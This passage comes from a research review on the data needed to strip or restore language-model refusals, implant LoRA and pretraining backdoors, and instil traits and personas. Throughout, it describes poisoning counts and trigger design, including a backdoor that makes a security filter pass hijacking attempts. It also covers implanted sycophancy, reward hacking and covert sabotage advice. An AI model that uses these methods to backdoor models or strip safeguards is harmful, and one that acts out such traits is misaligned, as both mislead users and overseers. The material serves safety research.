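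Qi and colleagues had earlier mixed refusals into the harmful data instead of training on them afterward. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding ten refusals to the 100 harmful examples lowered the share of top-scoring answers from 91.8% to 72.1%, and adding 100 lowered it to 23.0%. Refusals seem to have far more effect when they come last, probably because no harmful examples then counteract them. The comparison is loose because the models and scoring differ.

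Zhang and colleagues do not name their training method, but the low learning rate suggests full fine-tuning. Ten steps under Adam at 2 × 10⁻⁵ can move every weight by about 0.0002. In an adapter, only the entries of B would reach that size, and they are multiplied by the small entries of A, so the weights would change much less. A low-rank repair would probably need a higher learning rate or more steps, though not necessarily more examples.

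*SLDR* (2026) describes a low-rank repair for models that have undergone LoRA fine-tuning on a mixture of task data and harmful examples. It trains another adapter on harmful prompts with safe replies. This adapter is limited to selected layers, which is meant to protect what the model has learned about its task. The work supports the idea that an adapter can restore refusals, but it does not establish that one example would be enough.

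### Recovery after harmless fine-tuning

Most customers who weaken a model's refusals do so by accident, so repairs also need to work on models trained on harmless data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used each model as released, along with versions they trained further on 256 or 10,000 refusals. The additional training brought those versions' attack success rates to zero.

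Full fine-tuning for five passes over 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of the released Llama model from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate rose from zero to 85.7% for the version with 256 extra refusals and from zero to 59.6% for the version with 10,000, so even thousands of additional refusals gave only modest protection. The released model's rate was no higher, at 71.2%, after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples instead of 100.

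These rates are much higher than the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues found after 50,000 examples. The two experiments used different models, judges and training settings. Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate and small batches, close to the settings that had produced 46.4% in the older experiment. With a rank-32 adapter, the released Llama model reached only 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

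Again, a few examples were enough to restore refusals. For both Llama and Qwen, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Guo and colleagues report five passes over the safety examples in batches of eight, or about ten gradient steps for ten examples and 35 for 50. They call this supervised fine-tuning but don't specify whether it changed every weight or only an adapter.

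The same repair did not restore other abilities. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples had lowered one Llama version's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 66.5% to 30.6%, where guessing would give about 25%. After 50 safety examples, the score was still only 32.7%, although the attack success rate had returned to its earlier level. This is what one would expect if the examples brought out an existing behavior and taught nothing new. In two of the eight cases tested, the repair also lowered accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions by more than ten percentage points.

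### Whether the model still recognizes harm

A model that stops refusing may have lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but no longer refuse the harmful ones. The refusal rate is the same in both cases. If the model can still make the distinction, ten examples could plausibly be enough to restore refusals, but teaching it the distinction again should take many more.

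Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes on the internal states of eight original chat models to separate harmful from harmless requests. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the numbers a model computes at a given layer and token. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data. Of these, 120 had rank-16 adapters trained on 1,600 examples in 200 steps, and the other 18 were fully fine-tuned. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points.

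At the last token of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every fine-tuned model, including one that answered 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the last token before the reply, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, and 87% in the others. Across all the models, those with a larger rise in harmful answers tended to keep less of the separation (a rank correlation of −0.87).

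The change also came early. Cao and colleagues tracked one run for each model and dataset. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median separation before the reply had fallen to 50% after 25 steps, or 200 examples. By then, the share of harmful requests answered had risen by 9 percentage points, out of an eventual rise of 22.

Some of the near-perfect separation at the request arose because the harmful and harmless test requests came from different collections. On requests from new sources, models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the request and 46% before the reply. This difference between the two positions is smaller than on the original test data but still large.

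These results are correlations, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. A probe can detect information that the model does not use. The change at the last token before the reply is also hard to interpret, because the model computes the first word of its answer from the state there. A model about to comply would probably have a different state at that token, whatever made it comply.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested what causes refusals by intervening on the internal states of 13 open chat models. In each model, removing a single direction suppressed refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. These experiments show what produces refusals in an intact model, but not how fine-tuning affects them. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026)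 builds on this finding to propose a repair that would copy the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights without using any training examples.

Guo and colleagues copied internal states into a damaged model from the version that still refused, at the position where the reply begins. They then measured how strongly the damaged model favored refusal words over compliance words. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the lost preference. The model computes its next word directly from that state, so copying it almost guarantees this result, which is therefore weak evidence that the damage is in the last layer.

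The smaller effects at earlier layers are more informative because they suggest that the damaged model can turn a healthy intermediate state back toward compliance, which would fit damage in the later layers. However, Cao and colleagues found that the separation before the reply had already shrunk by the middle layers in five of their eight models. It is therefore still unclear where the damage occurs, and the location may differ between the experiment that used full fine-tuning and the one that used mostly low-rank training.

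A simpler intervention left the weights unchanged and made the damaged models begin every reply with an apology. This lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety-related information survived, but a refusal naturally follows an apology, whatever the request. The test would be more convincing if the models still answered harmless requests after the same opening.

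Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient that a refusal produces at each weight matrix and split it into rank-1 pieces. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 20 largest pieces accounted for 92% of the total squared size. Adding only the largest pieces to a damaged model's weights restored its refusals. They report needing 20 pieces in the main text but mention 50 in the appendix. Either number would fit within an adapter of ordinary size, so a low-rank change is enough to restore refusals.

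The low rank is partly expected because each token contributes one rank-1 piece to the gradient at a matrix. A conversation of 40 tokens therefore cannot produce a gradient with a rank above 40, whatever its subject. A more informative result is that the gradient from a single general refusal overlapped strongly with the average over the whole set of refusals, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. That would explain why one refusal can substitute for many. A comparison with unrelated examples would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusals.

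The repairs are probably the best evidence that a model can still recognize harmful requests after its refusals are removed. One short refusal cannot teach a model what counts as harmful in 11 categories. Yet the repaired Llama model refused all the harmful test requests and still solved math problems, so it must already have been able to tell them apart. But math problems are very easy to tell from harmful requests, so the repair may not have fully restored the model's original distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

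### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. A request for help with a fraudulent advertisement, for example, shares much of its wording with a request for help with an honest one, and training a model to refuse the first can connect the refusal to the shared wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a version of Llama 3 that its developer had modified to stop refusing. They trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, but do not report the number of passes or whether the training was low-rank.

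They also had GPT-4o rewrite the training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. The model refused 3.6% of these rewrites before training and 100% after training on refusals alone. When the training also included harmless examples with a higher weight, it still refused 71.4%. The same model refused 45.4% of looser rewrites, which kept less of the original content. The model thus refused harmless requests more often when they more closely resembled the training data.

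More harmless data did not necessarily help. With about 22,000 general Alpaca examples mixed in, the model refused 95.75% of grade-school math problems, none of which it had refused before. With 248 harmless examples based on the rewrites instead, it refused 0.99%. The gap was smaller for a modified Qwen2.5 model, which refused 30.4% and 0%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miss unusual ones, but such errors could hardly explain a gap this large.

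Models trained on the matched examples were slightly less safe than those trained on the Alpaca data. On the 330 harmful requests, the attack success rate of the Llama model fell from 84.6% to zero with the Alpaca data and to 2.1% with the matched data. On another set of harmful requests, the final rates were 1.4% with the Alpaca data and 8.0% with the matched data.

One-example repair mostly avoided this problem, since the repaired models kept their scores on math, database queries and summaries. But the training was very light, and stronger corrections did have side effects. When Zhang and colleagues added the refusal gradient to the weights at more than 1.2 times its normal strength, the model began to reject ordinary requests. Training on more safety examples also lowered the model's performance on the task it had learned, and made it only slightly safer.

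Xue and colleagues also tested their models on harmless requests written to look harmful. The Llama model refused 16.8% of these before training, 99.9% after training with the Alpaca data and 59.2% after training with the matched data, even though the matched data had almost eliminated refusals of math problems. The tests of one-example repair could have missed a similar side effect.

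## Experiments on the number of examples a backdoor needs

Restoring refusals brings back something the model used to do, whereas a backdoor also has to tie a reply to a new cue. In low-rank fine-tuning experiments, implanting a backdoor has taken from about 15 to about 1,000 examples.

### A sweep from 0 to 50 altered examples

Lelle tested the effect of the number of examples most directly, by training dozens of adapters that differed only in their random seed and the number of altered examples. Every run added the altered examples to the same 546 clean ones and made between five and six passes over the data at rank 16. The table gives the attack success rate on 60 hijacking attempts preceded by the trigger, for two sizes of the same base model. Cells with a ± give the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

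| Altered examples | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% (one run) | 0% (four runs) |
| 5 | 0% (one run) | 26% ± 25 |
| 7 | – | 66% ± 11 |
| 10 | 2% (one run) | 85% ± 10 |
| 15 | 31% ± 9 | 96% ± 4 |
| 20 | 73% ± 17 | 100% (one run) |
| 24 | 94% ± 6 | – |
| 25 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |
| 50 | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

On the smaller model, ten altered examples had no measurable effect, and 24 produced a success rate of 94%. The 100% rate at 25 examples comes from a single run, although the paper later treats it as the average of three. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 94% and 97% throughout, so a buyer who tested the adapter only on its advertised task would not have noticed the backdoor.

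Lelle kept the number of training steps fixed, so using more altered examples also increased the total number of times they appeared in training, from about 58 with ten examples to 140 with 25. Ten examples might therefore have been enough with more passes over the data.

The larger model reached a 90% success rate with 15 examples, while the smaller one needed 23. Lelle's summary cites 58% at five examples on the larger model, but that was the best of three runs, and the other two reached 3% and 15%. Model size may not fully explain the difference between the models. A rank-16 adapter for the 7B model has more than twice as many trainable parameters as one for the smaller model, and Lelle used the same learning rate for both, so each step may have changed the larger model's output more.

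Lelle also tried 25 examples on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from another family. Three runs averaged 71%, but one of them reached only 27% to 30%. On the original model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a longer trigger made of common English words gave 67%, 82% and 90%. With the original trigger, a rank-8 adapter averaged 53%. Saturation at 25 examples has therefore been shown only for one trigger phrase, one model and one adapter size.

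### Triggers that work too widely

A high success rate doesn't show that the model learned the intended trigger. Lelle's trigger phrase began with the word "per" and cited a section of an RFC, a kind of internet standards document. Lelle tested what the adapters responded to by putting 42 prefixes in front of the hijacking attempts, including citations of other RFCs and other technical standards, as well as unrelated phrases.

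After training on 50 altered examples, the adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B responded to citations of other RFCs 96% of the time, and 90% of the time when the citation had no section number. It responded to citations of other standards with the same structure only 17% of the time. The adapter had apparently learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general. Lelle calls this token-level generalization, because the behavior spreads much more to inputs that share a token with the trigger than to other inputs of the same kind.

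The backdoor became more reliable but less specific as the number of examples grew. In a run with 20 altered examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations triggered it 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%.

Llama 3.2 1B learned to respond to a different word from the same training data. In the two runs where the backdoor took hold, prefixes beginning with a lowercase "per" worked about 90% of the time or more, while other prefixes worked 6% to 10% of the time. A nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked 85% to 90% of the time, which Lelle attributes to the way Llama's tokenizer splits that word. Someone who wanted a secret citation as the trigger would instead have gotten a security filter that passes most attacks beginning with a common English word.

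With the longer trigger, the adapter responded to a narrower range of inputs. In the run that Lelle examined in detail, replacing the verb or the final code word lowered the success rate only from 82% to 78%, while writing the phrase in capitals cut it to 42%. None of the RFC citations triggered the behavior. The adapter in this run seems to have needed several words together.

The training data did little to rule out such shortcuts. The loss discourages the unwanted reply on clean prompts, so any feature that the altered examples share and the clean ones lack fits the training data about as well as the full phrase. This doesn't explain why Qwen came to respond to one word and Llama to another, a question Lelle leaves open. But it means that the success rate on the exact trigger is a poor guide to how often the behavior will appear on other inputs.

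### Absolute number and share of the data

Lelle never changed the amount of clean data, so the number of altered examples and their share of the training set rose together. For example, 25 altered examples made up 4.4% of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues varied the two separately in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. They made one pass over the data in batches of 32 and reported the median of five runs, but don't specify whether these runs used LoRA or full fine-tuning.

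The success rate for a given number of altered examples hardly changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The same held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was trained through OpenAI's service, by an undisclosed method, to answer in German after a trigger. With one pass over the data, the success rate exceeded 80% at between 50 and 90 altered examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

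Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the Llama results, where k is the number of altered examples and n the size of the whole dataset:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

With 20 altered examples, the formula gives 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. Adding three or four more altered examples to the larger dataset would make up the difference. The exact figures aren't very reliable, because an automated search picked the formula, and Souly and colleagues warn that many others would fit. The formula can't exceed 86%, although one of their models complied with 96% of triggered requests. A similar formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo reaches 80% at 32 to 37 altered examples, well below the range they observed. The weak effect of dataset size is more believable because it also appears in the raw results.

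Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest low-rank evidence in *SilentCall*. They trained 161 rank-64 adapters on Qwen3-4B for two passes each, varying the numbers of clean and altered examples. The backdoor made the model take an extra, unauthorized action while doing a user's task. No run reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 altered examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 altered examples, but showed no steady trend with their share of the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that 100 altered examples, meant to make a model reveal its training data, stayed about equally effective as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

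These results hold for a fixed number of passes over the data. One pass over a larger dataset takes more steps, but every altered example still appears once. If the number of steps is fixed instead, as in Lelle's runs, adding clean data makes each altered example appear less often. With ten times as many clean examples, each altered example would have appeared about 0.6 times on average instead of 5.6, and the backdoor would probably have failed.

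The altered examples also work better when they are spread through the training. When Souly and colleagues put them all at the end, 100 examples still worked but 20 did not. When the altered examples came first, the clean training that followed mostly removed their effect.

Pretraining, which adjusts every weight, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. In three runs per setting, 250 documents implanted the backdoor at every model size, while 100 failed to. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

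### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

The kind of clean data matters more than its share. For every altered example, Souly and colleagues included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. These refusals teach the model to comply because of the trigger rather than the harmful subject. When the researchers enlarged the dataset, they added only harmless conversations, so the ratio of refusals to altered examples stayed the same.

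Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that such contrast can decide whether a backdoor forms. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that such data can pass on a model's hidden traits. Models with adapters trained on these lists for ten passes never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained models responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

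Longer training does not explain the difference, because training on the 5,000 altered lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions and answers also produced none. The effect also occurred when the unusual content was visible in the data. After training on 600 answers with archaic bird names, Qwen3-8B wrote in a 19th-century manner in 8% of its replies to Michael. Adding 20,000 answers with modern bird names for other users raised the rate to 72%.

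Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the altered data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name always occur together, so training can attribute the trait to either. It favors the task, which is the stronger signal, and the trait then fails to appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule out that attribution. The predicted strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

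L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of altered and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the altered ones. The constants c and a measure how hard it is for training to attribute the trait to the name and to the task. With illustrative values of c = 1,500 and a = 50, 5,000 altered examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises L to 0.76. With the same clean data but only 500 altered examples, L is 0.25, so clean data can't fully replace altered examples. In the experiment, the German answers appeared with about 500 or more altered lists.

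The formula can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned the trait from 50,000 altered lists without any clean ones.

Clean data can also keep a backdoor confined to its trigger. When Pallakonda and colleagues used at least as many clean examples as altered ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors appeared on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When the altered examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The share of altered examples did not affect whether a backdoor formed.

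### The number of gradient steps

Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor's success depends mainly on the number of altered examples, but also on how many successive gradient steps include them. For evidence, they resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from a published checkpoint halfway through its pretraining. They used batches of 1,024 texts and taught the model to switch to German after a trigger. Depending on the run, altered texts appeared in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the batches that contained them.

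Placing clean batches between those with altered texts made little difference, so the training steps on altered texts need not be consecutive. When each batch contained more altered texts, the model needed more of them in total. This may be because the same number of altered texts then covers fewer steps. If they make up 10% of each batch, 1,000 altered texts are enough for about ten steps, but if they make up 50%, they are enough for only two. This explanation is plausible because Adam's step size is nearly fixed, so extra altered texts in a batch hardly move the weights any further.

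For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 reduced the number of altered examples needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20. This is also consistent with a backdoor requiring the weights to move a certain distance, since larger steps should cover that distance with fewer examples. But the same result would be expected if the number of examples mattered for some other reason.

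Some of the counts are closer together under this hypothesis. In Lelle's runs on the smaller model, ten altered examples would have appeared in about 50 of the 200 steps, 15 in about 70 and 25 in about 100. The runs that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages used a batch size of one, so 50 to 90 altered examples took 50 to 90 steps. The similarity may be a coincidence, though, because the models and learning rates were so different.

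Other results confirm that the number of training steps is not all that matters. When Souly and colleagues filled whole batches with altered texts, Pythia learned the backdoor in four steps, but it saw about 4,000 altered texts in those steps. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, raising the number of clean examples mixed with 1,000 altered ones from 795 to 3,181 would have increased the number of steps from about 110 to 260, nearly all of them with altered examples in the batch. If only steps mattered, the mixtures with more clean examples should have needed fewer altered ones, but they did not.

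Clarke and colleagues also found that once a batch contained fewer than one altered example on average, adding clean data lowered the success rate, although it would hardly have changed the number of steps with an altered example. Souly and colleagues themselves present the importance of this number as a question for further research.

### Why the counts differ so much

Lelle needed about 15 altered examples on Qwen 2.5 7B. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that a fixed-phrase backdoor, also trained with LoRA on this model, appeared only between 640 and 832 training samples. The number of passes over the data can't explain a gap this large between experiments. Counting repeats, Pallakonda and colleagues presented altered examples 1,500 times at their lower limit of 750 examples, compared with about 86 times for Lelle's 15.

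The difference in behavior is a more likely explanation. Lelle's model chose between two one-word labels, and the clean examples had already taught it to use both. The altered examples only had to change which label followed the trigger, which is close to pure elicitation. Pallakonda and colleagues had to teach their model much more, because it had to do the user's task correctly while also taking a specific action it would otherwise never take. Souly and colleagues trained models to output gibberish, switch languages or comply with harmful requests, all of which a language model can do easily, and they caution that more complex behaviors may need more data.

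Chance variation between runs also makes the thresholds uncertain. Lelle's success rates for the smaller model come from at most three adapters per count in each sweep, tested on only 60 inputs. With one mixture, Pallakonda and colleagues got success rates from 23% to 99.7% in four runs that ended with almost the same training loss. A threshold based on three runs could easily be off by several examples, and the error wouldn't be visible in the training loss.

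For harder behaviors, the available evidence comes from pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an attempt to plant a harmful action in a model with four billion weights by altering 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. That is about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as many as in the 250 gibberish documents. After assistant training, the backdoor worked on only 20% to 24% of tests, even though a test counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the action. These figures come from a single run. The comparison is also uneven, because Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor before any assistant training, and that training may have weakened the harmful-action backdoor.

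## Experiments on personas, traits and false beliefs

Researchers have implanted traits with as few as 20 examples, while the usual method of implanting a false belief uses 10,000 documents or more. Most of these figures are dataset sizes that the researchers chose, and few of the experiments tested whether a smaller dataset would also work, so most of them are only upper bounds on the number needed.

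### Traits from about 20 examples

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, implanted it in five open models with 7 to 20 billion weights by training rank-32 adapters for ten passes over about 20 conversations. In each conversation, a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the reply confirmed it. After training, the models also confirmed wrong answers.

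None of the training replies endorsed a mistake. They fit the rule "check the answer and report the result", but they fit the simpler rule "agree with the user" just as well. Lelle's backdoored models similarly followed a simpler rule when they responded to one word of the trigger phrase.

Africa and Mani excluded models in which a trait failed to appear, which could make 20 examples look more reliable than they are. But the exclusions probably made little difference for sycophancy. Africa and Mani planned five follow-up runs for each of the 25 smaller models (five base models with five random seeds each) and analyzed 124 of the 125.

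They also implanted reward hacking, exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, for instance by writing code that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem. This took about 1,000 examples, again at rank 32. The paper gives the number of training passes as five in one place and three in another. In their worked example, the trained Llama-3.1-8B exploited such flaws about 76% of the time.

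Africa and Mani did not vary the number of examples for either behavior, so the fiftyfold difference does not show that reward hacking is fifty times harder to implant. The training runs were also similar in length. The sycophancy runs took about 200 gradient steps with one example per step, and the reward-hacking runs took roughly 190 or 310 steps, depending on the number of passes, with 16 examples per step. Reward hacking may still need more examples, since its data covered five separate tricks and sycophancy requires only one simple rule.

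A small, uniform dataset did not always work. Africa and Mani used 50 examples to try to give models a preference for owls, but fewer than 20% of the 25 runs produced a measurable change, and they dropped the trait from the study.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a superstitiously optimistic manner with 24 or 26 examples, almost as few as in the sycophancy experiment. They then sampled replies from the trained model, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those replies, and repeated the process. Their main text doesn't specify the number of passes or whether the training was low-rank.

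Each round tests how many examples it takes to pass on a trait. With 30 or 40 sampled replies per round, the outcome depended on small details. The trait grew stronger in the series that began with 24 examples but almost vanished by the sixth round in the series that began with 26. A different trait, an effusive mystical manner, held roughly steady with either 250 or 1,000 replies per round. The extra replies did not make the trait stronger, which suggests that the effect saturated at 250 replies or fewer.

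### Correcting faults with hundreds or thousands of examples

The widest range of dataset sizes comes from attempts to remove bad traits. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten faults in open models with about two to seven billion weights. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and proposed 1,601 methods. Each method could use one GPU for about 30 minutes, and the agents could choose the number of examples, the number of passes over the data and the kind of training.

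| Fault to correct | Median number of training examples |
|---|---|
| Social bias | about 300 |
| Privacy violations | 350 |
| Deception, sycophancy, power seeking | 430 to 470 |
| Compliance with disguised harmful requests | 900 |
| Reward hacking | 1,000 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 1,490 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 2,010 |
| Claims that a source does not support | 2,800 |

These medians show how many examples the agents typically used, not the minimum needed. For seven of the ten faults, the number of examples was barely correlated with the score (rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.11). Power seeking was the clearest exception, with the worst tenth of methods averaging 286 examples and the best tenth 530. But the better methods also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show how adding examples to a fixed method would change its score.

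For sycophancy, the kind of training mattered more than the data. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen3.5-2B with some methods forbidden, and measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the best method closed. Supervised fine-tuning alone closed 4.5% of the gap when the agents could construct any data they liked, and 6.0% when they had to use public datasets unchanged. The best method closed 18.7% when the agents could also train the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself assigned, and 26.4% when there were no restrictions. Each figure comes from a single search.

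About 20 examples implanted sycophancy while hundreds removed little of it, but the two tests differ greatly. Africa and Mani needed models to accept wrong answers to one kind of arithmetic problem, whereas the agents had to improve scores on several different benchmarks at once. If the model failed to improve on even one benchmark, the whole score was zero.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 assembled about 2,400 examples that brought the model's score in a behavioral audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after its full alignment training. So few examples were enough partly because the agent tested more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The early version had also received some supervised training on alignment-relevant data, so the examples probably owed much of their effect to eliciting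 behavior the model had already learned.

### Manner and knowledge of real people

A model can pick up a person's manner without learning what that person knows. In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) tested this with transcripts of interviews with public figures. They trained a separate adapter on Qwen3-8B for each of 100 people, with three passes over an average of about 1,375 questions and answers. At the average answer length in their collection, that is about 116,000 words per person. For comparison, they trained a single adapter on 530,625 answers from 1,000 people in one pass.

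They trained on the older four-fifths of each person's interviews and used questions from the most recent fifth as the test.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Personality match | Answers that contradict known facts | Multiple-choice accuracy | Similarity to the real answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given only the person's name | 74.8% | 14.7% | 74.4% | 2.67 |
| Given 100 interview answers in the prompt | 74.8% | 13.8% | 75.4% | 2.73 |
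| One adapter per person | 77.8% | 16.6% | 79.0% | 2.44 |
| One adapter for 1,000 people | 61.4% | 18.2% | 76.3% | 2.33 |

The individual adapters matched personality best, but they contradicted known facts more often than the untrained model. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures how a person communicates but not what the person knows.

The personality match rose only slightly, from 74.8% to 77.8%. A language model rated each person and each imitation as low, neutral or high on five traits, and each level of difference lowered the match by ten percentage points. The imitation therefore moved closer to the person by 0.3 of a level, summed over all five traits. When Li and colleagues compared profiles drawn from a person's own earlier and later interviews, the match was 89.4%.

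The multiple-choice results complicate the conclusion about knowledge, because accuracy rose by almost five points with the individual adapters, so the models had apparently learned some facts. Perhaps they could recognize a correct statement but made up details when answering freely in the style of an interview. The test for contradictions may also have been unfair, because Li and colleagues drew the known facts from the later interviews, and the training data may not have included them. The results still suggest that training on over 1,000 examples of a person's speech doesn't make a model a reliable source on that person.

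### Traits from characters in stories

In the experiments so far, the training data showed an assistant or a speaker replying as the trainer wanted. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a less direct route, in which a model takes on traits of human characters in the stories it has learned to write. The paper reports training GPT-4.1 for one pass over 6,000 short stories, using OpenAI's undisclosed method. In most of the stories, one character gave another good advice. In some, the person seeking help became insulting, and the adviser stayed friendly but switched to subtly harmful advice.

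The researchers tested the model in ordinary conversations on new subjects, with another model playing the user. With 100 sabotage stories in the training data, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. The rate was higher with 2,000 sabotage stories. The experiment didn't test any number between zero and 100, so fewer stories might have had some effect. Each story was several hundred words long, so 100 of them contain far more text than the 20 conversations about arithmetic.

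The stories could pass on preferences that no character stated. The researchers trained rank-32 adapters on Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, for one pass over 4,000 stories. In one version, the adviser's body language suggested that they liked spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support, and in another it suggested the reverse. The advice was good in both. When the trained models had to choose between the two kinds of task, they chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after the first version and 16% after the second, compared with 43% after stories that suggested no preference. The researchers did not vary the number of stories.

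Some characters influenced the model more than others. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 for one pass over 8,000 stories, half about helpful characters and half about dismissive ones. The helpful characters began to talk about bees when someone told them not to do something, and the dismissive ones began to talk about crows. A second dataset swapped the animals. After training, the model adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The gap was smaller (about 30% against 20%) when both characters were polite and one asked for help instead of giving it.

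Copying word patterns could explain why the model mentioned an animal at all, but not why it favored one kind of character. When the researchers told it to be dismissive, it mostly switched to the dismissive characters' animal, so it had learned that habit too. It seems to have learned what each type of character does and then applied the pattern that fit the persona it was showing.

When incidental objects such as a branded cup linked characters in the stories to universities, GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of characters from elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of characters from other universities 21.7% of the time. The stories were otherwise drawn from the same set. The same number of stories can have quite different effects depending on who appears in them, which could matter for anyone who counts examples.

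### Open Character Training

The best-documented method for training a full persona, rather than a single habit, uses more than 12,000 texts. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. They first wrote roughly ten first-person statements describing each persona.

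The next stage, distillation, copies behavior from one model to another. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the statements and answered a set of prompts in character. The model in training answered the same prompts in its usual manner. Maiya and colleagues then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one reply over another. For an in-character reply y⁺ and an ordinary reply y⁻, the basic loss is

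L = −log σ(β[(log p(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁺)) − (log p(y⁻) − log p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives a reply, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β was 0.1. At the start, p equals p₀, so the difference in brackets is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises it to 20, the loss falls to about 0.13. Each pair gives the model one reply to move toward and one to move away from. Maiya and colleagues added a term that directly rewards the in-character reply and another that discourages large changes.

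In the last stage, Maiya and colleagues trained the model on text it had generated about itself. The partly trained model answered ten prompts, such as a request for an encyclopedia-style biography of itself, 1,000 times each. It also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations between two copies of the same persona. Training took one pass over these 12,000 texts, or 375 gradient steps. Both stages of training used rank-64 adapters, which the researchers then merged.

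One experiment tested whether the trained model would adopt its persona in the second turn of a conversation that had begun without it. The original model wrote the first reply, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more." This is difficult because language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. A separate classifier predicted which of the 11 personas had written the second reply. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of each persona's replies it identified with how often its predictions were right, and has a maximum of 1.

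| Model | After distillation only | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
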